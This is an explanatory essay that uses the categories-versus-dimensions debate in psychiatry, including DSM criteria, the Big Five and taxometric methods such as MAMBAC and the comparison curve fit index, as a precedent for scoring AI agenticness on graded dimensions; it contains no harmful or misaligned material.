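# Categories and dimensions in psychiatry and personality science as a precedent for scoring AI agenticness

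## Psychiatric categories, personality traits and the proposal to score AI agenticness

Psychiatrists mostly use categories to describe how people differ, while personality psychologists mostly use dimensions. A category is a class that a case is either in or out of, so a patient either has a diagnosis such as major depression or does not. A dimension is a continuous scale on which every person has a position, so everybody has some amount of extraversion. For decades, psychiatrists and psychologists have argued over whether dimensions would describe mental disorders better too.

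AI researchers now face a similar choice. Companies sell AI systems that write and run software, control a web browser or drive a car with little human direction, and researchers and regulators want to know how far a given system acts on its own. They could sort systems into agents and non-agents, but several researchers prefer to score each system on multiple graded dimensions of agenticness, the degree to which an AI system pursues goals through its own actions with limited outside direction. The psychiatric argument is much older and has far more data, so it may serve as a precedent.

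### Diagnosis by counting criteria

American psychiatrists take their diagnoses from the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, whose current edition is DSM-5-TR. The first two editions, published in 1952 and 1968, were written when psychoanalysis dominated American psychiatry. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) recounts that the names of disorders in the 1952 edition assumed a theory of their causes. Depression, for example, was called a "depressive reaction", meaning a reaction to some stress.

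Clinicians working this way disagreed about diagnoses. Around 1970, hospital statistics from New York and London showed very different proportions of schizophrenia and manic-depressive illness. Using interviews, videotapes and case records, a research team traced the difference to inconsistent diagnosis. Many patients diagnosed with schizophrenia in New York would have received a diagnosis of manic-depressive illness in London.

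Eli Robins, Samuel Guze and their colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis provided the remedy by writing explicit criteria for about a dozen disorders, deliberately leaving out causes. Robert Spitzer, who led the revision of the DSM in the 1970s, built on their work, and DSM-III brought the approach to the whole profession in 1980. For a typical disorder, the manual now lists features that a clinician can observe or ask about and gives the number a patient must have, often with a minimum duration and conditions that rule out the diagnosis.

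The format was meant to make diagnosis reliable, so that two clinicians who see the same patient reach the same diagnosis. A psychoanalyst and a biological psychiatrist may disagree about why a woman is depressed but still agree that she sleeps badly, has lost weight and has the required number of symptoms. The DSM-III task force left validity, meaning whether the criteria pick out a coherent condition, for later. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, a 2025 paper on diagnostic validity, describes this order as deliberate. The task force had too little evidence to validate its categories and hoped that validation would follow once clinicians had a common vocabulary. Robins and Guze had already proposed validating diagnoses through family studies, laboratory findings and follow-up of patients over time, though they conceded that psychiatry mostly lacked the laboratory findings.

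Accounts differ on whether even the first goal was met. Surís and colleagues credit structured interviews, in which every interviewer follows the same script, with documenting acceptable reliability. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dueling Diagnoses*, a review of the DSM's rivals, describes reliability as persistently low, with worse results as the tests improved. The script may explain part of the difference, since two people asking identical questions are more likely to agree than two clinicians in an ordinary clinic.

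### Heterogeneity and comorbidity

The criteria-count format has drawn two complaints ever since. One is that patients with the same diagnosis can have very different symptoms, a problem called heterogeneity. The usual example is borderline personality disorder, a severe condition that involves unstable relationships, moods and self-image. DSM-5 lists nine criteria for it, and a patient must meet at least five for a diagnosis.

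A patient either meets a criterion or does not, so nine criteria allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns. Patterns with five, six, seven, eight or nine criteria qualify for the diagnosis, and there are 126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256 of them. Cavelti, Lerch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Heterogeneity of borderline personality disorder symptoms in help-seeking adolescents* that two patients with the diagnosis may share only one criterion. This is because two sets of five drawn from nine must overlap by at least one (5 + 5 − 9 = 1), but need not overlap by more. The two invented patients in the table below both qualify.

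| Criterion (abridged) | Patient A | Patient B | Share of 506 adolescent outpatients who met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantic efforts to avoid abandonment | yes | no | 21.5% |
| Unstable, intense relationships | yes | no | 40.3% |
| Identity disturbance | yes | no | 26.7% |
| Self-damaging impulsivity | yes | no | 25.7% |
| Suicidal or self-harming behaviour | yes | yes | 78.1% |
| Unstable mood | no | yes | 57.7% |
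| Chronic emptiness | no | yes | 43.7% |
| Intense or uncontrolled anger | no | yes | 37.5% |
| Brief paranoia or dissociation under stress | no | yes | 32.2% |

Someone who met only the first four criteria would resemble Patient A much more closely than Patient B does, and would get no diagnosis.

The rule permits 256 patterns, but a clinic will see less variety than that. The last column of the table shows how often Cavelti and colleagues found each criterion among patients aged 12 to 17 at a German outpatient service. The service took in young people for risk-taking and self-harm, which partly explains the 78%. With rates this uneven, some patterns must be far more common than others.

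The remaining variety among patients still matters for treatment. According to *Cluster analysis of personality traits in psychiatric patients with borderline personality disorder*, existing treatments reduce suicidal, self-harming and impulsive behaviour but do less for depressive symptoms, perhaps partly because the label covers a mixture of patients. *Underlying Dimensions of Borderline Personality Disorder*, a 2025 systematic review, attributes some of the heterogeneity to the diagnostic criteria, which combine lasting personality traits with symptoms and specific behaviours.

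The numbers are larger for other diagnoses. *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* gives 16,400 symptom profiles that qualify as major depression and 636,120 as post-traumatic stress disorder. The depression figure is so high partly because it counts sub-symptoms and their direction separately, so sleeping too little and sleeping too much make two profiles. It is therefore not directly comparable with the 256.

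The other complaint concerns comorbidity, two or more diagnoses in the same person. If diagnoses named separate conditions, one might expect most patients to have only one. Sunderland, Vescovi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-occurring mental and substance use disorders in Australia 2020–2022*, analysed a national survey of 15,893 people that covered eleven diagnoses. About 46% of those who had met criteria for any disorder in the past year had met them for at least two. Only 24.7% of people with major depression had it alone, and 51.2% had two or more other disorders. Alcohol use disorder was the most likely to occur alone, but only half of the people with it had no other disorder.

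*Reconstructing Psychiatric Diagnosis* cites a 1999 study in which 36% of psychiatric outpatients had three or more diagnoses. But people in treatment are not typical. In the Australian survey, people who had used mental health services in the past year had about four times the odds of having three or more disorders rather than one.

Some of this comorbidity results from the rules for counting diagnoses. The first DSM, designed to produce population statistics, did not allow a second diagnosis. DSM-III allowed several but ranked them, so that some diagnoses excluded others. The 1987 revision dropped the ranking, and Surís and colleagues report that comorbidity in population studies then rose sharply. Sunderland and colleagues used DSM-IV but set aside its exclusion rules, and would have counted fewer double diagnoses if they had applied them.

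Rule changes do not explain the pattern of the overlap as easily. In the Australian data, the mood disorders correlated with one another at 0.77 on average and the anxiety disorders at 0.53, while obsessive-compulsive disorder and alcohol use disorder correlated at only 0.21. Shared wording explains part of this pattern. Major depression and dysthymia, a milder and longer-lasting depression, have similar symptom lists, and they correlated at 0.92. Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, goes further and thinks that many people with five DSM diagnoses have one underlying condition. Correlations alone cannot settle that hypothesis about causes, but similar thinking led researchers to HiTOP, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, a dimensional alternative to the DSM built from symptom correlations.

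### The Big Five

Personality psychologists start from everyone, including people with nothing wrong with them. Their most familiar scheme, the Big Five or five-factor model, describes a person by positions on five traits:

- extraversion: how sociable, energetic and assertive a person is
- neuroticism: how readily a person feels anxiety, anger or low mood
- openness to experience: curiosity and a liking for new ideas
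- agreeableness: how cooperative and considerate a person is
- conscientiousness: how organised and self-controlled a person is

Psychologists identified the five personality traits with factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated measures. People don't have to meet a set number of criteria to be described by these traits, and someone in the middle of every scale is described as fully as someone at the extremes.

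The scores also predict life outcomes. *Dueling Diagnoses* lists links between the five traits and mortality, criminality, performance at school and work, life satisfaction and mental disorder. Low agreeableness combined with low conscientiousness, for instance, is associated with impulsive and aggressive problems such as those in substance use disorders. The same review describes a 2021 study by Monika Waszczuk and colleagues, who followed adolescents, trauma-exposed primary care patients and psychiatric patients over time. Personality traits predicted the onset of disorders, the persistence of symptoms and trouble functioning better than past diagnoses did. This is evidence that a trait score can provide information a diagnosis lacks. Waszczuk's team acknowledged that the traits may cause the disorders or only reflect a common vulnerability.

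Some psychologists go further and regard the symptoms of personality disorders as extreme versions of ordinary traits. On that view, Patient A and Patient B should each get a set of scores, which would preserve the differences between them but would not provide a yes-or-no diagnosis.

### Agenticness as a matter of degree

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, notes that no definition of "agent" is widely accepted, and loosely describes agents as systems that are agentic to a significant degree. There was still no consensus on what defines an agent in January 2026, according to a governance framework for agentic AI that Singapore published that month, which Raji and Bashir (2026) quote in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*.

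One way around the problem is to stop asking which systems are agents. In 2023 Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from the AI company OpenAI, defined agenticness as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" while people supervise it only a little. They saw no clear line between agents and a language model such as GPT-4, then their company's best, and they called agenticness a property as opposed to a category. They split it into four components:

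- Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals it can achieve.
- Environmental complexity covers such things as long time spans, several parties and the use of outside tools. A program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Rule-based customer service software has little.
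- Independent execution is how reliably it works without human intervention.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turned the idea into a scoring scheme. They compared seven computer science definitions of an agent, published between 1995 and 2024, and drew four dimensions from what the definitions had in common. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment. Goal complexity is how elaborate a goal the system can form or pursue. Generality, which they concede is not explicit in every definition, is the range of tasks and domains the system can handle. Each dimension has six ordered levels, from 0 to 5.

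| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a human principal dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task | Minor impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Several tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Minor impact through human intermediaries, or intermediate impact in a simulation | One goal, with a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks |
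| 3 | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Minor physical impact, intermediate impact through intermediaries, or comprehensive impact in a simulation | A complex goal split into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive impact through intermediaries | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human cognitive work |
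| 5 | All tasks without oversight | Comprehensive physical impact | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their autonomy scale from the one that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. They assign efficacy levels using a grid that combines the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it works in. Three quite different systems can therefore all score 3 on efficacy: one with a small effect on the physical world, one with a moderate effect through human intermediaries, and one with near-total control of a simulation. The diagnosis of borderline personality disorder has a similar problem, because people can qualify for it with different combinations of symptoms. Moving from categories to dimensions does not remove this heterogeneity if each dimension also combines unlike things. Kasirzadeh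 and Gabriel offer the grid only as initial guidance and expect others to adjust its weights.

A system's agentic profile consists of its four scores, which are not summed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrated this with profiles of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program; the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 on its own; the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools such as a browser; and a Waymo self-driving car.

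| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Newer models have long superseded both language models, so their rows are useful only as worked examples. They do show why one might keep the scores separate. Adding them up would give Waymo 14 and Claude 13, which makes a car and a chatbot with a browser look similar. The separate scores show that the car acts more independently and on the physical world, and can do little except drive. Adding would also assume that every step on every scale is the same size, and nothing in the level descriptions supports that.

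Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the scores by judgement rather than measurement, and some could have been different. They give AlphaGo a 1 for efficacy because it works inside a game whose rules it cannot change. Yet they also credit it with complete mastery of that game, and a rater who took mastery for comprehensive impact would have given it a 3 on the same grid. They report no check on whether a second rater would agree with them. Psychiatrists were in a similar position before DSM-III, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have at least written their levels down.

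It is also unclear that these are the right four dimensions. Both schemes include goal complexity, and autonomy is close to what Shavit and colleagues call independent execution, but the lists otherwise differ. Shavit and colleagues hold that agenticness is independent of physical embodiment and that many digital systems have more of it than most robots do. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, working in the physical world raises a system's efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also make the generality of a system's capabilities a dimension, while Shavit and colleagues treat it as conceptually distinct from agenticness, although their definition of goal complexity includes range.

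The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* offers another list, suggesting that policymakers distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades only autonomy, which it treats as a design decision that developers can make separately from the system's capability. The AI lists came from reading and argument, whereas the Big Five came from data on people, and there is not yet a comparable body of scores for AI systems that could be used to choose between the lists.

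### The comparison with psychiatry

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel borrow from the regulation of self-driving cars and cite no work on psychiatric classification. Raji and Bashir do reach for an analogy when they discuss the muddle over definitions, but theirs is with privacy law. The comparison with psychiatry is mostly an inference from two literatures that grew up separately, and it has to earn its keep point by point. Three candidate lessons look worth testing:

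1. A cut-off on a continuous scale can be arbitrary, so a rule that calls a system an agent from some level upwards may mark a convenient point and no real break.
2. Separate measures may share latent factors, unobserved quantities that move several scores at once, in which case four scores hold less than four scores' worth of information.
3. People who must decide, whether to treat a patient or to license a system, still need categories, however good the dimensions are.

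Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves give a reason to take shared factors seriously. They expect that better reasoning may raise both a system's autonomy and its goal complexity. If so, a single improvement to a model would look like two separate improvements.

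## How to tell a difference in kind from a difference in degree

A cut-off on a scale is arbitrary only if no real break lies at that point, so the first candidate lesson depends on whether researchers can find such breaks. Psychologists call a category a taxon when it reflects a real discontinuity in the data rather than a chosen cut-off. Everyone outside the taxon belongs to its complement. A dimension has no such discontinuity. Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, use cats and dogs as their example of a difference in kind, and tall and short people for a difference in degree.

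Ruscio (2015) notes that people may vary along one or more dimensions within a taxon, within its complement (the people outside the taxon), or within both. A disease with mild and severe cases can therefore be a taxon, as long as something also separates the people who have it from the people who don't.

The distinction matters partly because it suggests different causes. Ruscio and Wang expect a dimension where many influences add up, such as a little genetic risk and a little stress. A taxon would need a cause that is either present or absent, or causes that combine to push a person over some threshold. But inferring a cause from a taxon is risky. Haslam (2009), in *The taxon concept is not taxonic*, notes that some causes produce groups with blurred boundaries and in-between members. He concludes that being a taxon is a matter of degree, though not arbitrary.

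### Three meanings of "dimension"

"Dimension" is also ambiguous. Hopwood, Morey and Markon (2023), in *What is a psychopathology dimension?*, separate three uses of the word, each with a stricter empirical standard than the one before:

- A continuous variable is any set of measures that someone adds up or averages. A clinician who totals a patient's answers on a depression questionnaire has one. So would a clinician who added shoe size to spelling ability.
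- A unidimensional dimension is a set of measures that hang together, so that a single factor accounts for what they share.
- A distinct dimension hangs together and can also be told apart from its neighbours. A depression scale and an anxiety scale might each be coherent, yet rise and fall together so closely that they amount to one scale.

HiTOP, the dimensional alternative to the DSM, uses the word "dimension" in the strictest sense, according to *The Philosophical Foundations of HiTOP*, a lead author's summary of a paper on the system's assumptions. The four AI scales that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed have so far met only the loosest standard. Their levels are ordered, but nobody has shown that the things each scale combines go together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also expect autonomy and goal complexity to be linked, which gives some reason to doubt that the two are distinct.

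Even if a factor model met the strictest standard of fit, that would not rule out a taxon. Suppose half the people in a sample have influenza. Fever, cough and fatigue will correlate across the sample because the sick people have all three, and a single factor will account for the correlations very well. We need evidence other than the factor's fit to tell whether there are two groups.

### Blurred edges

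Looking for a gap in the scores doesn't work either, because two distinct groups can overlap on an imperfect measure. Sex is a good example of a taxon, and men and women differ in average height, but many women are taller than many men, so height alone can't reliably identify a person's sex.

The blurring can even make two real groups look like one population. If two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, the combined scores form a single hump unless the averages are more than two standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and treat a sharp cutoff as a difference in kind. An exam has a sharp pass mark, but the candidates one mark above and one mark below it are nearly the same.

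### The sliding cut

Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, suspected that a taxon underlay vulnerability to schizophrenia, and from the 1960s he and his colleagues developed the taxometric method to test such suspicions. The method uses several imperfect measures because the relations between them can reveal groups that no single measure shows. The list of Meehl's papers in the University of Minnesota's *Taxometrics using Coherent Cut Kinetics* (2014) includes early trials in which the team tried to identify people's sex, which was already known, from their answers to a personality questionnaire.

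The easiest procedure to follow is MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"), which Meehl and Yonce (1994) set out in *Taxometric Analysis .1. Detecting Taxonicity with 2 Quantitative Indicators*. The researcher takes two measures of the same supposed condition, calls one the input and the other the output, and ranks people by their input score. The researcher then makes a cut near the bottom of the ranking and subtracts the average output score below the cut from the average above it. The researcher repeats this, moving the cut up a little each time until it is near the top, and plots the differences in order as a curve.

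The table below works this out for two invented cases. In the first, 100 of 200 people belong to a taxon. Members average 20 points on the output measure and everyone else averages 10. A cut in the middle of the input measure puts 90% of each group on the correct side. The second case has no groups. The input and output measures are both bell-shaped and correlate at 0.6, and the output has a standard deviation of 5 points.

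| Share of people below the cut | Difference in output, taxon | Difference in output, dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 5.8 |

A taxon produces a curve with a peak. When the cut is near the bottom, the 20 people below it are all non-members, who average 10, and the 180 people above it are 100 members and 80 non-members, who together average 15.6. A cut in the middle separates the groups about as well as the input can, and the averages are 19 above it and 11 below. When the cut is near the top, the people above it are all members, but the people below it are a mixture again. The difference between the averages at any cut is 10 points times the difference between the proportion of members above the cut and the proportion below it, so the curve is highest where the cut separates the groups best.

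The dimension produces a dish-shaped curve. The few people beyond an extreme cut are very unusual on the input, so they also tend to be unusual on the output, while everybody else is close to average. A cut in the middle leaves many ordinary people on both sides, so the two averages are closer together. The difference between the averages is *r* × *s* × *f* / (*P*(1 − *P*)), where *r* is the correlation, *s* the standard deviation of the output, *P* the share of people below the cut and *f* the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. As the cut moves towards either end, *f* shrinks, but *P*(1 − *P*) shrinks faster, so the difference grows.

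The taxon example assumes that input and output are unrelated within each group. If they also correlate there, which researchers call nuisance covariance, the ends of the curve rise and the peak is harder to see. A rare taxon is also hard to identify, because its peak moves so far to the right that the curve looks like one side of a dish, and a dimension with a long upper tail can produce almost the same shape. The theory also took time to settle, and in 1974 Meehl's team conceded that it could not yet prove that the peak falls near the best cut.

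Meehl used several procedures and trusted their results only when they agreed. Two other common ones are MAXEIG and L-Mode. MAXEIG moves a window along one measure and calculates how strongly the other measures correlate inside it. If there are two groups, the correlation peaks where the window holds an equal mix of them, and otherwise it stays flat. L-Mode combines all the measures into one factor score for each case and checks whether the distribution of scores has two peaks.

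### Putting a number on the curve

For decades researchers judged the curves by eye, comparing them with textbook examples drawn from ideal data. Real data are often lopsided, and a researcher hoping for a taxon could usually find a slight peak. In 2007 John Ruscio and two colleagues introduced the comparison curve fit index to replace judgment by eye. The researcher generates two kinds of artificial data, one with two groups and one with only dimensions, both matching the real data in features such as sample size, score distributions and correlations. The researcher then applies the same procedure to each kind, and the index measures which of the resulting curves the real one resembles more.

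*Using the Comparison Curve Fix Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses* (Ruscio, Carney and colleagues, 2017) defines the index as the real curve's typical distance from the dimensional curve, divided by the sum of that distance and the real curve's distance from the categorical curve. If the real curve lies 0.1 from the dimensional curve and 0.3 from the categorical one, the index is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The index runs from 0, the strongest support for a dimension, to 1, the strongest support for a category. Results around 0.5 are inconclusive, and researchers commonly set aside anything from 0.45 to 0.55.

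In simulations where the right answer was known, the index identified it 98.0% of the time, and 99.4% of the time once the 5.2% of ambiguous results were left out. But the simulated data always had one of the two structures being compared, and the index can't show when both fit badly. With real data, the index can also vary between procedures. *Minimization of Childhood Maltreatment Is Common and Consequential* reports values of 0.12 with MAMBAC, 0.31 with L-Mode and 0.45 with MAXEIG for a scale that detects people who play down childhood maltreatment. All three values favor the same structure, but the MAXEIG result would have been almost uninformative on its own.

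### What four decades of tests found

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) gathered 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. Leaving out ambiguous results, the full paper has 240 dimensional findings and 53 taxonic ones, or about four and a half to one. The paper's stated ratio of five to one seems to count the ambiguous results as dimensional. The average index was 0.40.

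Haslam and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between mental disorders and related problems, which averaged 0.42, and normal variation such as personality and attitudes, which averaged 0.36. None of the 17 subject areas they compared clearly supported taxa, and anxiety disorders, mood disorders and personality disorders were all clearly dimensional.

Haslam and colleagues compared clinical samples, where cases are common, with community samples and did not find more taxa in the clinical ones. The averages were 0.401 and 0.410. They made this comparison to check whether the studies had missed rare disorders, since a survey of a thousand people may include only a handful of cases.

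Six psychological variables remained as candidates for taxa: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of aggression), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. Each had taxonic findings from at least two independent research groups and more findings for a taxon than against. Haslam and colleagues admit that this standard is low. Most of the six had been replicated only once, and paedophilia had four findings for a taxon and three against. The researchers also noticed that nearly all the candidates involve a specific behaviour or preference, and speculated that habit and learning may sometimes create a category where biology had not.

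In the older literature, 107 of 185 findings made without the index were taxonic. After allowing for subject matter, Haslam and colleagues put a dimensional conclusion at 4.88 times as likely when researchers used the index (this has to mean odds, because about a third of the clear conclusions without the index were already dimensional). They infer that many of the early taxa were spurious. For schizotypy, the supposed vulnerability to schizophrenia that Meehl built the method to find, 29 of 33 findings supported a taxon without the index, compared with one of 11 with it.

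### How a sample can create a category

The index cannot correct for a badly assembled sample. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, October 2026), a review of autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and language disorders, shows how much this may matter. It found 14 taxometric studies, which together reported 85 analyses. All five articles devoted to ADHD as a disorder concluded that it was dimensional, and so did both articles on language impairment. The studies that tested whether autism as a whole is a taxon concluded that it is.

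But every one of those autism studies had, or probably had, a mixed sample. Mixing can happen when researchers recruit patients and healthy people separately and pool them, select subgroups by different criteria, or discard some unaffected people to raise the proportion of cases. Across the review, 20 of the 31 analyses with evident or suspected mixing gave taxonic results (64.5%), compared with 8 of the 54 others (14.8%). This is only a correlation, and the autism studies account for much of the mixing and most of the taxa, so the same pattern could appear if autism really were a taxon.

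Toffalini and colleagues therefore simulated people who varied along a single continuous trait with a bell-shaped distribution. Each person had scores on three noisy measures of the trait, which accounted for 77% of the variation in each measure. People in the top 1% received a diagnosis. The researchers then drew 1,000 people from the general population, of whom only about ten would have the diagnosis, and added another 1,000 recruited because they had it. They repeated this 1,000 times. For comparison, they simulated single samples of 2,000 people from the same population.

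| | Mixed sample | Single sample |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in it | 1,000 from the population and 1,000 recruited for their diagnosis | 2,000 from the population |
| Median index, all procedures combined | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Range of the middle 95% of runs | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.40 to 0.58 |
| MAMBAC alone (median) | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| MAXEIG alone (mean) | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| L-Mode alone (mean) | 0.88 | 0.53 |
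| Number of clusters preferred by a standard clustering method | 2 | 1 |

The lowest value in any of the 1,000 mixed runs was 0.80. A researcher who saw that would confidently report a taxon, although none existed. This happened because the recruiters had unintentionally left the middle of the scale nearly empty. In the mixed sample, about 1,010 people come from the top 1% of the trait, about 950 from the bottom 95%, and only about 40 from the range between.

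The comparison is less clear than the two medians make it look. An index of 0.47 is inconclusive, and some of the single samples scored above 0.55, the usual threshold for identifying a taxon. Toffalini and colleagues think nuisance covariance is probably responsible. The simulation shows that mixing can create a spurious category, but also that an unmixed sample quite often fails to reveal a dimension. Half the simulated sample was recruited for its diagnosis, which is a large share, although Toffalini and colleagues say it is broadly in line with the studies they reviewed.

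Haslam and colleagues had looked for the same effect in their larger collection and found no clear relation between mixed samples and the index. The two results may be compatible. Pooling two groups that already overlap heavily would distort the index only a little, while pooling the general population with its most extreme 1% distorts it a lot, and a yes-or-no code for "mixed" doesn't distinguish these cases. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the different results.

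The evidence for autism, one of the six candidates, is therefore poor. *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, for instance, reports a MAMBAC index of 0.862, about what the simulation produces from a pure dimension. Its estimated taxon included more than a third of the participants, and Toffalini and colleagues list its sample as mixed. They regard only one analysis, a secondary one of unaffected siblings alone, as relatively free of the problem. They say that whether autism is a category or a dimension remains open until someone tests it in a sample from the whole population.

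### The case for disease categories

In *Categories vs Dimensions*, a July 2026 commentary in Psychiatric Times, Ghaemi and Ruffalo, two American teachers of psychiatry, argue that psychiatry should not presume dimensions. They call the DSM unscientific and agree that personality traits are dimensional, but they object that reformers treat any overlap between two disorders as proof of a single dimension. Gastric ulcers and coronary artery disease can both cause chest pain, and no doctor concludes that they are the same disease. They argue that schizophrenia and bipolar illness are likewise two genetic diseases that share a minority of their features.

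They are right that two groups can overlap and still differ in kind. In the invented example above, the taxon is real by construction, yet a tenth of each group falls on the wrong side of the best cut. This weakens arguments for a difference in degree that rely only on comorbidity or blurred boundaries, but not the taxometric evidence, because Meehl designed his method for groups that overlap.

The ulcer example also conflates whether two conditions differ from each other with whether either is discontinuous with good health. Height and blood pressure are different things, but both are dimensions. Ghaemi and Ruffalo list the severity of coronary artery disease among medicine's dimensional problems a few paragraphs before they use the disease to illustrate a category. Two disorders could have separate causes and treatments but no natural threshold, which is roughly what HiTOP means by distinct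 dimensions.

Ghaemi and Ruffalo propose choosing between the models by counting how many features two conditions share. If most features overlap, there is one dimension, and if most diverge, there are two categories. They suggest 90% overlap as a sign of a true dimension but don't say where the figure comes from. The count would depend heavily on which features someone chose to list. It would also give wrong answers, since people at opposite ends of one continuous scale may have hardly any features in common.

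Ghaemi and Ruffalo argue that schizophrenia and bipolar illness are categorical because twin studies show both to be almost entirely genetic. Even if their heritability is that high, the conclusion does not follow. Height is also strongly heritable, and it comes first on Ghaemi and Ruffalo's own list of dimensions. Down syndrome is a category because a person either has the extra chromosome or doesn't. By contrast, they describe schizophrenia and bipolar illness as sharing about a third of their associated genes, which implies that each involves many genes, and many small influences usually add up to a dimension. They could still be right if those influences combined to push people over a threshold, but that would need separate evidence.

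They also note that every patient with schizophrenia has psychosis, while about half of patients with bipolar illness never have it. The claim about schizophrenia is partly a matter of definition, because the diagnostic criteria require psychotic symptoms. Emil Kraepelin, the German psychiatrist who first separated the two illnesses, was less sure of the boundary by the end of his career. *Clusters, lines and webs* reports that in 1922 he warned against applying his system too rigidly, because many cases shared features of different categories.

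None of this shows that schizophrenia is a dimension. In the analysis by Haslam and colleagues, psychotic disorders averaged below 0.5, but the margin of error included 0.5, so the result is inconclusive. *Evolving Concepts of the Schizophrenia Spectrum* treats the question as unresolved and mentions a compromise in which a continuous spectrum of proneness to psychosis contains one or more hidden categories. The evidence gives much less support to Ghaemi and Ruffalo's view that borderline personality disorder should remain a category. Personality disorders other than schizotypy averaged 0.30 in the Haslam analysis, one of its most clearly dimensional results.

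Ghaemi and Ruffalo's better argument is that the course of an illness, its genetics and its biological markers should count as much as which symptoms occur together, which is the main basis of HiTOP. Most taxometric studies have the same limitation because they use symptom scores. *The Philosophical Foundations of HiTOP* replies that HiTOP does use such evidence, though only after the symptom structure is in place, and that it would adopt discrete categories if taxometric or other findings supported them. So far, the wider evidence has not clearly favoured categories. *Beyond DSM Categories*, from 2026, argues that patients' long-term course fits bounded disorders no better than their symptoms do, though clinicians still find the categories useful.

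### Chatbots, agents and the missing middle

All of this research is about people, so applying it to AI is an inference. A team that wants to know whether agents are a distinct kind of system might collect 200 plain chatbots, which only answer questions, and 200 products that companies built and sold as agents, then score them all for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The scores would almost certainly form two clusters, and the comparison curve fit index would probably be high. But the team would get that result even if agenticness were continuous, because it would have repeated the recruiting mistake in the autism studies.

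Some chatbots can search the web but do nothing else, and some coding assistants edit files only after a programmer approves each change. Neither fits well on a list of plain chatbots or a list of purpose-built agents, so a team working from two such lists would tend to leave them out. A survey such as *The AI Agent Index* sensibly covers only agents, but anyone who added a batch of chatbots to it for comparison would have a mixed sample.

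A better study would choose systems by a single rule unrelated to agenticness, such as every AI product released in a given year with more than a certain number of users. It would also need many systems. Ruscio and colleagues used samples of 300 to 1,000 in their simulations, and scales with only six levels would leave many systems tied.

There could still be a real discontinuity, most likely between systems that have some means of acting and systems that have none. A language model that can only return text to a reader cannot delete a file, however well it plans, but the same model can if it is connected to a command line. This resembles the kind of cause that Ruscio and Wang associate with taxa, in which two things must be present together, because planning changes nothing directly without tools and tools change little without planning. If the break is real, it should also appear in measures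 that aren't based on tool access, such as how long a system works without human input or how much harm its mistakes do. Otherwise the break would exist only by definition, just as schizophrenia involves psychosis by definition.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores give a reason for doubt. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy, which implies that a system that only produces text already acts on the world a little, through the people who read it. This blurs the boundary, but the difference could still be one of kind. The case for a difference in kind would be weaker if the consequences rose steadily as a system gained the ability to search, then to run code in isolation, then to change files with approval, and finally to change them without it. Having no means of acting would then be only the lowest point on a scale, as drinking no alcohol is the lowest point on a scale of alcohol consumption.

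Developers could test this directly by adding permissions to one model, one at a time. A sudden jump in its effects at the first permission would be evidence for a break, but only in that model. Similarly, *The Philosophical Foundations of HiTOP* points out that a person can pass abruptly from health to illness even though the population varies continuously. If different models jumped at different permissions, scores across all systems could still vary smoothly, and a line between agents and non-agents would not mark a break shared by all the models.

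## Where to draw a line on a continuous scale

Taxometric studies suggest that most mental disorders are continuous, and agenticness may be continuous too. That seems to count against every threshold, meaning every point on a scale at which a case enters a category. The argument has four steps:

1. The trait is continuous.
2. So no point on it is a natural boundary.
3. So any threshold is arbitrary.
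4. So any threshold is unjustified.

A continuous cause can have an abrupt effect, so step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 alone. For example, temperature is continuous, but water freezes at 0 °C. A trait could likewise vary smoothly across the population while disability or relapse jumped at one level, which would be a natural place for the line. To rule this out, researchers have to plot the outcome against the trait and look for a jump.

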